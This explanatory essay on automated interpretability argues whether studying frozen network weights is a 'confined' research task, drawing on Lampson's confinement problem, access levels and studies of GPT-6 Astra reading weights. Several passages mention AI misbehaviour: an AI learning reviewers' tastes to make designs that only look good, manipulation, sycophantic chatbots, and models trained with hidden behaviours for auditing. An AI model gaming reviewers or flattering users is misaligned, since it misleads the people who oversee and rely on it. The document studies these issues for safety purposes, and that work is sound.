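# Automated interpretability on frozen weights as a confined research task

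## How AI systems study a finished neural network

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to work out how other neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers that nobody writes by hand. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, developers set the rules of training, and training then adjusts billions of internal connections until the network does its task well. The trained network may still be unreadable. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the mechanisms inside it. For years people did this work by hand, often one neuron at a time, but since about 2022 AI systems have done a growing share of it.

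Once training ends, a neural network's weights can be stored in a file indefinitely, and every experiment on them is a computation. An AI system studying the network therefore seems to need only that file and a computer to run it on, without the laboratory it would need to study cells.

### A small network that closes quotation marks

In the programming language Python, a piece of text can open with a single or a double quotation mark but must close with the same one. OpenAI researchers trained small networks on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, which left few connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how one of these networks picks the right closing mark.

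The network reads code as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and holds a list of numbers for each token. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text it reads. Its activations are the values that its internal units take on a given text, so they change with the input. The simplest unit is a neuron, which multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (this rule is common, but others exist). For example, if the incoming values are 1 and 0, the weights are 3 and −2, and the constant is −1, the activation is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 − 1 = 2. If the two incoming values are swapped, the sum is −3, so the neuron outputs 0.

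The quotation-mark network is a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer's layers hold two kinds of parts. MLP blocks (for "multi-layer perceptron") are banks of neurons that work on each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" at the current token and a "key" at each token it can look back to, gives most weight to the tokens whose keys match the query best, and brings over a "value" from them. Every part adds its output to the token's running list of numbers, known as the residual stream:

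stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers can split the network's computation into separate contributions because its parts combine only by addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this property as central to this kind of analysis.

The first MLP block turns an opening quotation mark into two signals in the residual stream. One detects that the token is a quotation mark, and the other classifies its type. In a later layer, attention uses the detector signal as its key and the type signal as its value, so later tokens attend to the opening mark and copy its type. The network then predicts the matching mark. These few parts and their connections form a circuit, a subset of a network's components that together carry out a specific task.

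In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct things, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports a neuron in an image network that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Attention heads also mix functions, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from the difficulty that even a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

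For this reason, researchers often look for features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of many activations, thought to stand for one thing, such as text in Portuguese. The usual explanation for neurons' mixed roles is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons took on mixed roles even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

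The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of feature directions *d*:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

where *b* is a fixed offset. In the classic version, training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *z* values, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. These dictionaries get large. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, use one with 131,072 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google.

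The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features found also depend partly on the SAE itself and the text it was trained on. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

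### What "frozen" leaves out

Frozen weights are the learned numbers of a finished network, called the subject network, held fixed while someone studies it. Holding them fixed rules out training, so nobody can watch an ability form. It also rules out updating, so any fault the study finds stays in the network. Finally, it leaves out deployment, when people use the network and its answers have consequences.

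In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a research agenda that breaks all of these limits. Barez imagines a doctor who questions a network's diagnosis, spots a wrong assumption in the explanation and asks for a correction, after which an agent permanently changes the network. The agenda also includes monitoring networks during training. Barez contrasts this agenda with "read-only" systems, which extract information from a network without changing it.

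Frozen weights still allow many kinds of experiment. Researchers can run the subject network on any text and record every activation. They can also intervene by changing an internal value or a weight and measuring the effects downstream. In the quotation-mark network, they could erase the type signal and check whether the network still produces the right closing mark. They make such changes to a working copy for the duration of the experiment, so the original file stays the same. Training an SAE is also possible, because it updates only the SAE's weights.

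### Labels, circuits and audits

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. AI systems now help with all three steps, but the tasks people give them differ considerably in their inputs and expected outputs.

Labelling takes one unit, usually a neuron or an SAE feature, together with inputs that activate it, and returns a short description in words. An early system for this was MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues built for image networks. For each neuron MILAN collects the 15 images that activate it most strongly and marks the regions where it is active. Call those regions *E*. MILAN then searches for the description *d* that gives the highest value of

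log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these regions as *d*. The second measures how likely a person would be to use *d* regardless of the neuron, so subtracting it penalizes phrases that fit almost everything. The theory calls for λ = 1, but that produced clumsy English, so in practice λ is 0.2. Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions, with three annotators describing each of about 20,000 units.

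MILAN's descriptions of networks it had not seen in training agreed with human descriptions better than those of earlier methods did. But it gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that people had connected with food, instruments, and yellow and green animals. Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy. Later labellers make subtler mistakes. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that a language model had labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. Further tests showed that the main trigger was informal French, so the first label had captured the topic of the examples but missed their language.

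Circuit analysis identifies the mechanism a network uses to perform a task, which is specified by a set of prompts. Researchers first find the circuit, meaning the components that matter for the task, and then explain what each component contributes. In one much-studied task, the prompts describe Mary and John going to a store and John giving a drink to someone, and the network should supply "Mary". Researchers traced this behavior in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, to 18 attention heads, which they sorted into six groups by function. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) automates the explanation step. Its system receives 20 prompts and a list of components already known to belong to the circuit, then groups the components and describes each group.

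Auditing starts with a concern about a whole network and should end with a verdict on that network, supported by evidence. In an early audit, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether blurring all faces in the training images to protect privacy had kept 12 image classifiers from learning about faces. They used MILAN to label the neurons, then inspected by hand those whose labels mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth. Networks trained on ordinary images had 213 face neurons. Those trained on blurred images still had 142, and several of these appeared to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces.

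The same team also audited a classifier that had learned to read class names written in the corners of its training images. MILAN labeled 300 of 1,024 neurons as responding to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on test images with misleading names, where the classifier had scored 58.8%. The researchers had used misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete. When they chose the number without such images, the gain was 3.1 points. An audit also relies on outside knowledge because someone has to decide which traits are unwanted before the search begins.

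### From one-shot labels to agents

Before MILAN, automatic labelling could only choose from a list that researchers had drawn up in advance, so it could not report anything they had not thought of. MILAN replaced the list with free text in 2022. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of a specially trained labeller. GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and each explanation was scored by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that reached 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The explanations also covered only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI said it hoped for models that would form, test and revise hypotheses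 as a human researcher does.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an interpretability agent for image networks. Such an agent is a language model that chooses, runs and interprets its own experiments on a subject network. MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a handful of cases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor that writes its experiments as free-form code. By 2026 interpretability agents were also studying language models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent starts from a plain request, such as one for features related to Spanish, and finds the features before it explains them. With the two stronger of the three models they tried, its revised explanations beat the one-shot label for about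 80% of features, by the system's own measures. More freedom does not always improve the results. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls across six published circuit analyses, and it matched the human explanations about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

### Finding an answer and knowing that it is right

Tan and colleagues tested AI agents under conditions close to those of a system working alone with a file of model weights. Ten agents each received a concept, a fixed language model and a fixed SAE, and had to find the feature that best represents the concept. They had no internet access, wrote their own test texts and decided when to stop. The best agent, running on the model Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, against 85.56 for reference features from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Agents came near the reference at picking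 features that distinguish texts about the concept from other texts, with a best score of 92.91 against 98.92. They did much worse at picking features that push the model's writing toward the concept when the feature's direction is added to the model's activations, with a best score of 31.47 against 57.75. They also often misread their own measurements.

Tan and colleagues could see all this because they had the reference features and a separate set of evaluation texts, which the agents did not. The agents could run as many experiments as they liked, but they could not look up the answer. For most networks that people care about, no such answer exists. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), the project page for MAIA, notes that accuracy is hard to measure when the ground truth, an answer known independently of the explanation being tested, is unknown. This leaves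 open whether a system that has only the file can learn the truth about the network, and whether it can know that it has.

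## What it means for a research task to be confined

A research task is confined if its inputs, experiments and checks all lie inside a fixed, closed set of materials. For automated interpretability, the materials would be the subject network's weights, the AI system that studies them, and a computer to run both. The idea began in computer security, as a problem about software that users had no reason to trust.

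Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. A cautious customer gives the service access only to the data it needs. Even then, the service may do its job badly or leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. It is hard to solve completely because a program can encode information even in the bill for its services.

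Lampson pointed out that bad work leaves evidence, since the customer can show the wrong outputs, while a leak usually leaves no sign. But errors in explanations of neural networks are harder to detect than errors in a payroll program, whose sums anyone can redo. A label can fit the texts that the explainer has seen and still miss the feature's main trigger, as happened with Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's informal-French feature.

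These concerns give "confined" three separate senses. A task has confined inputs if it needs no information from outside the closed materials. It has confined outputs if it has no effects outside those materials. It has confined evidence if nobody needs an outside test to know that the answer is right.

A task can be confined in some of these senses and open in others. Someone can forecast tomorrow's weather from a sealed archive of past measurements without affecting anything, but they have to wait until tomorrow to check the forecast. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and someone who has the scrambled version of a password can crack it by scrambling one guess after another until one matches. The match proves that the guess is right, so both inputs and evidence are confined, but the task can still affect the outside world because the password opens somebody's account.

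Lampson also wrote that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when a program runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program." A program that works unconfined may stop working once confined. Similarly, anyone can put an AI research agent on a disconnected machine. Calling its task *inherently* confined is a stronger claim, because it means that the agent could still find the answer there and that people could still know it was right.

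### Why alignment researchers wanted confined tasks

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it relies on systems that learn what people want or approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called such knowledge "human models" and asked for more work on systems that do without them.

Their main reason concerned audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people review the design. If the AI has no information about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what they approve of, it may produce designs that merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. For illustration, imagine two AIs that each produce 100 designs, 40 of them good, and reviewers who approve every good one. If 6 of the first AI's bad designs also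 pass, 40 of the 46 approved designs are good, or 87%. If the second AI has learned the reviewers' tastes and 45 of its bad designs pass, only 40 of 85 are good, or 47%.

They also worried that a programming error could reverse a system's goal, which would be less dangerous if the goal concerned puzzles than if it concerned human preferences. A system without a good model of human psychology would also be less able to manipulate people.

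Avoiding human models requires useful tasks that people can specify without referring to humans, and Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that these are hard to find. A system that proves theorems does not by itself make the future better. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who designed it.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing else. Hubinger notes that such a model might still create other models that do consider the outside world. STEM AI is also the only one of the 11 proposals that could not be used for alignment work, because its safety depends on never modelling people. It might therefore make powerful AI easier to build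 without making that AI more likely to be aligned.

Interpretability on frozen weights seems to avoid this problem. A matrix of numbers is as abstract as anything in mathematics, yet understanding it could help with alignment. Hubinger's survey includes a related proposal, Microscope AI, in which people train a network to predict a dataset and then study the network's internals to find out what it learned, without ever using it as an agent.

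But a language model's weights come from training on human writing, so an agent that explains them is partly studying a model of people. It also needs to know a lot about people to describe what it finds. So even on a disconnected machine, the work loses much of the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

Some researchers came to see this knowledge as an advantage. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, Schulman and Wu of OpenAI proposed training AI systems to do alignment research. They considered language models well suited to it because the models come "preloaded" with information about human values. The plan limits the models' connections, since they would not need "unrestricted access to the internet", but it does not limit what they know about people. People would review the models' work, and the three researchers expected reviewing it to be substantially easier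 than producing it.

### An argument in four premises

The case for treating interpretability as a confined task starts with how convenient neural networks are to study. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared them with brains. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, do not know how strong the connections are, and eventually lose access to the neurons they have studied. Researchers studying an artificial network have none of these problems, and their recordings contain no noise. Different laboratories can also study the same network. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know that a particular neuron in the image network InceptionV1 detects cars.

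Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, used similar points to argue for automation in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), calling interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of its experiments run on a computer, so an agent needs only a model and some computing power. Many of its findings can also be tested causally, for example by ablating (switching off) a component. Existing software toolkits support many such experiments.

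These points suggest the following argument:

- **P1.** The file contains the whole object of study, and the object does not change.
- **P2.** Every experiment that the task needs is a computation on that object.
- **P3.** Researchers can check the results against the object itself.
- **P4.** Neither the work nor its product needs to touch the outside world.

If all four premises hold, the task is inherently confined. P1 and P2 are meant to establish that its inputs are confined, P3 that its evidence is, and P4 that its outputs are.

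Chenhao Tan's own claims are weaker, covering most experiments and many findings. The same talk describes a new bottleneck: agents can now run the experiments, but people struggle to review and trust the results.

### When the object is given but the answer is not

P1 and P2 can hold while P3 is in doubt. The simplest way to check a result is to rerun the experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often because the code did not run properly. These failures reflect badly on current practice but do not refute P3, since rerunning the code was enough to expose them. However, a successful rerun shows only that the numbers can be reproduced, and the interpretation of them could still be wrong.

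Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a deeper objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. Alignment researchers cannot safely deploy a model to find out whether it will do harm, so they measure proxies, such as honesty tests or probes of the network's internals. An agent can compute a probe's reading exactly, but how much that reading reveals about later behavior is a fuzzy question, and more computation on the same weights may not answer it.

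Some alignment tasks come with a clear test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained models to remove one fault at a time, such as deception or a tendency to flatter. People had chosen in advance which benchmarks would be used to judge each fix, so the evidence was available during the run. On average, after six hours of trying changes and building on those that raised the score, the agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Such a task meets the definition of a confined task because all its evidence is inside the closed materials. It does not meet P3, which requires the subject network itself to be enough, because the network did not supply that evidence.

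P4 can fail even if the other premises hold, as with password cracking. An agent on a disconnected machine may affect nothing while it works, but people usually commission an audit to help them make a decision, such as whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone catches the error. Microscope AI also exists to inform human decisions. In Lampson's terms, the agent's report is a "legitimate" channel, like the bill, because the customer has to receive it. P4 is therefore much more plausible for the agent's work than for the report it produces.

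### Four levels of access

P2 is also unclear about inputs. "A computation on the network" could mean a calculation with its weights or a test that runs it on a million web pages.

The usual classifications of access do not separate these cases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only query a system and see its outputs, from white-box access to its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access adds information about training and deployment, such as code, data and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks forms of access by how close they bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, and notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. Both schemes describe what a developer reveals about a system, but confinement depends on how much a study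 brings in from the world. This can be described with four levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the studying system may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The weights only | Reading a weight matrix |
| 2 | Runs on inputs it makes up | Testing a chatbot on invented users |
| 3 | Data collected from the world | Labelling a neuron from web text |
| 4 | Human labels, planted answers or records of use | Judging whether a chatbot flatters its users |

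Reading a weight matrix needs only level 1. Take the neuron with weights 3 and −2 and a constant of −1. If its incoming values are *a* and *b*, the neuron is active exactly when

3*a* − 2*b* > 1

This follows from the weights and the rule for computing a neuron's output, and anyone can verify it with arithmetic. Both the inputs and the evidence are confined. The inequality does not show what *a* and *b* stand for, so a researcher has to trace them back through the earlier layers to find out. Olah writes that people can sometimes read whole algorithms off the weights this way, though it is tricky.

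At level 2, the studying system can design its own inputs. For image networks, one method starts with random noise and gradually changes it to make a chosen neuron more active. Olah's example is a neuron that seems to detect dog heads. If the method produces only an eye, the neuron probably responds to eyes rather than whole heads. The experiment uses no photographs, although someone still has to recognize the eye.

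Labelling a neuron from web text needs level 3, because the explainer's passages come from a collection of other people's writing. The label then depends on the collection as well as the network. For example, a neuron that responds to Portuguese may look inactive if the collection is all in English. Checking the label against further passages also needs level 3, while asking people whether the label is a good description needs level 4.

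Auditing a chatbot for flattery (sycophancy) spans several levels. At level 2, an agent could invent users with poor business plans and record how often the chatbot praises them. But some plans deserve praise, so somebody has to judge when it is excessive. The auditor also needs to know what actual users say to the chatbot to find out whether it flatters them.

In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that was sycophantic. The company's offline evaluations had "generally looked good", although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. A defender of P3 could reply that a better offline test might have caught the problem, but the company recognized the gap only after the launch. OpenAI also found that in some cases the chatbot's memory of a user, which is not stored in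 the weights, made the sycophancy worse. Records of use can also be misleading. In a trial before the launch, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, perhaps because people tend to like flattery.

Researchers can make an audit easier to score by first training hidden behaviors into the model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models trained this way, along with an agent that tries to find the behaviors. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model under audit. The agent could do much of its searching at level 2, but the researchers needed level 4 to know whether it had succeeded.

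*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This holds, at most, for the inputs the auditor tries.

### Between a theorem and a drug trial

Mathematical proof comes closest to a fully confined task. Mathematicians can write proofs in the language Lean, and a program called the kernel can check them step by step without a laboratory or expert opinion. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. For proofs that might be deliberately misleading, it recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted environment and that a separate tool check the proof against it. Even then, the statement may not express what the person meant.

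A computer could check the claim that a neuron is active when 3*a* − 2*b* > 1. It could check the claim that a neuron detects flattery only if someone first defined flattery in terms of the network's inputs, and people would still have to decide whether the definition captured what they mean by flattery.

Drug development is at the other extreme. *Step 3*, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) guide to clinical research, warns that laboratory and animal studies are "not a substitute" for studies in people. It reports that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third. These figures imply that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of published figures and found overall failure rates of about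 80–91%. They attribute 77% of the failures to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect. Several of them belong to organizations that oppose animal testing, but the FDA's figures also show a high failure rate.

Part of the difficulty is that cells and animals only stand in for patients. Interpretability has an advantage here, because researchers can study the same network that people will use. But they lack the conversations, instructions and stored memories that the network will receive in use. They can record some of these and add them to the closed materials, though this requires level 4 access, and the records cover only the uses that people have already found for the network.

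## Reading the weights without running the network

At access level 1, a system has only a network's weights and a description of its architecture. In principle these are enough, because together they determine what the network does on every possible input, as *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out. A finding that follows from the weights alone would hold even for inputs no one thought to test. People could also inspect a network they considered too dangerous to run.

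Anyone who has the weights can also run the network, so level 1 restricts the method without limiting the information available. This restriction is hard to enforce. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave AI agents 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing network weights. On the reading tasks, the agents could use numerical code but could not run a forward pass, which is one run of the network on an input. The benchmark's software enforces this rule by monitoring each agent's arithmetic for the chain of operations that makes up a forward pass. A cap on computing power would not have worked, because some of the permitted matrix calculations use more of it than a forward pass does.

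### Detecting a copying head

Some attention heads copy. When such a head attends to "Mary" earlier in the text, it makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), showed how to detect this from four of the network's matrices. The embedding matrix *W*<sub>E</sub> turns a token into a list of numbers. The head's value matrix *W*<sub>V</sub> extracts what the head will carry, and its output matrix *W*<sub>O</sub> writes that into the residual stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying them gives

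*M* = *W*<sub>U</sub> *W*<sub>O</sub> *W*<sub>V</sub> *W*<sub>E</sub>

*M* has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount by which attending to token *j* directly raises the score of token *i*. For a head that copies everything, *M* has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Real heads are messier, so Elhage and colleagues summarized *M* by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of *M* is a mixture of tokens that *M* turns into a multiple of the same mixture, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the scores of the tokens in it, as copying would. If λ is negative, it lowers them. The copying score compares the sum of the eigenvalues with the sum of their absolute values:

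copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|

Suppose a network's vocabulary has only three tokens, and one of its heads has this matrix:

| Effect on the score of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" | Attending to "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "fish" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This head copies "cat" but swaps "dog" and "fish". The eigenvalue for "cat" is 2. The eigenvalue for an equal mixture of "dog" and "fish" is 1, because the swap leaves the mixture unchanged. The eigenvalue for "dog" minus "fish" is −1, because the swap reverses its sign. The score is (2 + 1 − 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 2/4 = 0.5. If the head copied all three tokens, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, the score would be 4/4 = 1.

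The calculation still takes little compute for real networks. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so *M* would have 2.5 billion entries. But each head works with only 64 dimensions, so multiplying the same matrices in a different order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

A head can score 1 without copying every token. For example, with two tokens, a matrix whose rows are (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so it scores 1, even though attending to the second token lowers that token's own score. The test also doesn't measure where the head attends, which depends on its query and key matrices and on the text, or what later layers do with the result. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number.

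Few questions about a network can be answered by multiplying four matrices. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains why other weights are harder to read. Even if researchers had a perfect list of features, the network would still have to read and write them through fewer dimensions than there are features. This is thought to produce "interference weights", which can strongly connect features that never interact on real data. Someone who has only the weights has no data to distinguish these connections from the ones the network uses.

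### What GPT-6 Astra could use

In November 2026 a team at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could get much further. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could "natively" read and write the weights of other networks, and they called this weight-space programming. Their experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, sorted them roughly as follows:

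| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra worked with | Did it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw numbers | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw numbers | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name a small language model's language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | Raw numbers and a recording of one failure | No | 0% to 100% success |
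| Write networks that play three games | 20,000 | Descriptions of the games | No | Beat a fully trained network at one |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python | Up to 50 passes | Beat trained networks |
| Pick the flattering Gemma 3 model | 270 million | Python | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Reduce loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | Python | Up to 50 passes | 7.9% to 48.1% on a mathematics test |

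Honnibal, who created the language-processing library spaCy, objected that the post's summary made these look like one ability. He compared it to a magician who repeats a trick by a different method each time, so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation for the previous one. Only the tests that involved naming games and shapes, and the car repair, used raw numbers without code, on networks of at most 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python.

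Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the MIT team released every prompt, reply and piece of code, and that an audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns confirmed that Astra had only the tools each experiment allowed. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to interpret the results.

### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

The game networks are the most direct test of level 1. Takehi and colleagues trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra received each network's 17,253 weights as text and had to name the game in a single reply, without tools. It identified all four correctly, reporting 99% confidence for Breakout.

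The prompt also labelled the network's inputs as "agent", "moving objects", "reward targets" and so on, which is information from outside the weights. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows how much these labels reveal. Three lines of Python plot the size of the first-layer weights attached to each grid cell as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognize. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the games from these pictures.

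The pictures are a by-product of training. If an object never appears in some cell, training never adjusts the weights for that cell, so they keep their small starting values. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes each map as close to a record of where the objects appeared. Maier similarly notes that in the networks that draw shapes, the output weights connect directly to pixels, so they are already close to pictures. Astra described outlines when the networks drew filled shapes.

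Astra still had to extract these pictures from a list of numbers without running any code. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw color values of an image as a text file, without its width or height. Astra correctly guessed that the image was a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades". It may read a small network's first layer in a similar way, by picturing the numbers.

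Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested how much a model can work out about a game from a network's weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which shows that both were using the weights and not just guessing from the prompt. The team then trained networks on three games of its own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. It also found exactly six holes in a network that had trained for less time and used only six. But it wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, where a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid, it never identified the ship as the source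 of the bullets. In the third, where "up" and "down" fire shots, it identified what those actions do in one run in three.

Astra had therefore recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed what the actions do. An auditor would care more about the actions, because a network with a harmless layout could still behave badly.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) next gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 weights each, without class names. Several had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Claude named the dataset and correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions without otherwise changing the network. Claude found the group in its new place but named the classes as though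 they were still in the standard order, so every name it gave was wrong. Claude also guessed CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence, when Ahmed scrambled the weights.

Another of Ahmed's classifiers sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described the classifier's training images as animal photographs and labelled one output "frog", although the feature favoring that output responded most strongly to trees. Ahmed concluded that Claude was doing accurate arithmetic on a few layers and filling in the meaning from datasets it remembered. The study mostly used single runs of one model, but its result matches that of the inequality 3*a* − 2*b* > 1, which also didn't show what its inputs meant.

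Smaller models can do some of this reading too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, published the day after the MIT post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that an open-weight model had named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. It was still working on Freeway when he published. Goworek and colleagues later ran the same model 33 times on each game. It was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 with shuffled weights, so it can read something in the weights. But at the success rates they measured for Willison's three games, one run on each would get all three right only about 5% of the time, so Willison probably had good luck, unless his settings suited the model better.

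### Networks that began as programs

Reading the weights works best on networks whose weights were set directly rather than learned through training. When Astra writes a network for Breakout, it first designs a strategy of predicting where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, then sets the weights to carry it out. One such network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero.

Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate copy of Astra, and asked each to translate it into ordinary Python code. The models could analyze the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tested. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks.

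This is the most complete reading of a network from its weights in these studies, and the researchers could check it by comparing moves. But the reading depends on how the network was made. In the network that Astra wrote, most units act as on/off switches with one clear function. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08, and the computation is spread across them.

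### Copying heads, a car and a looping model

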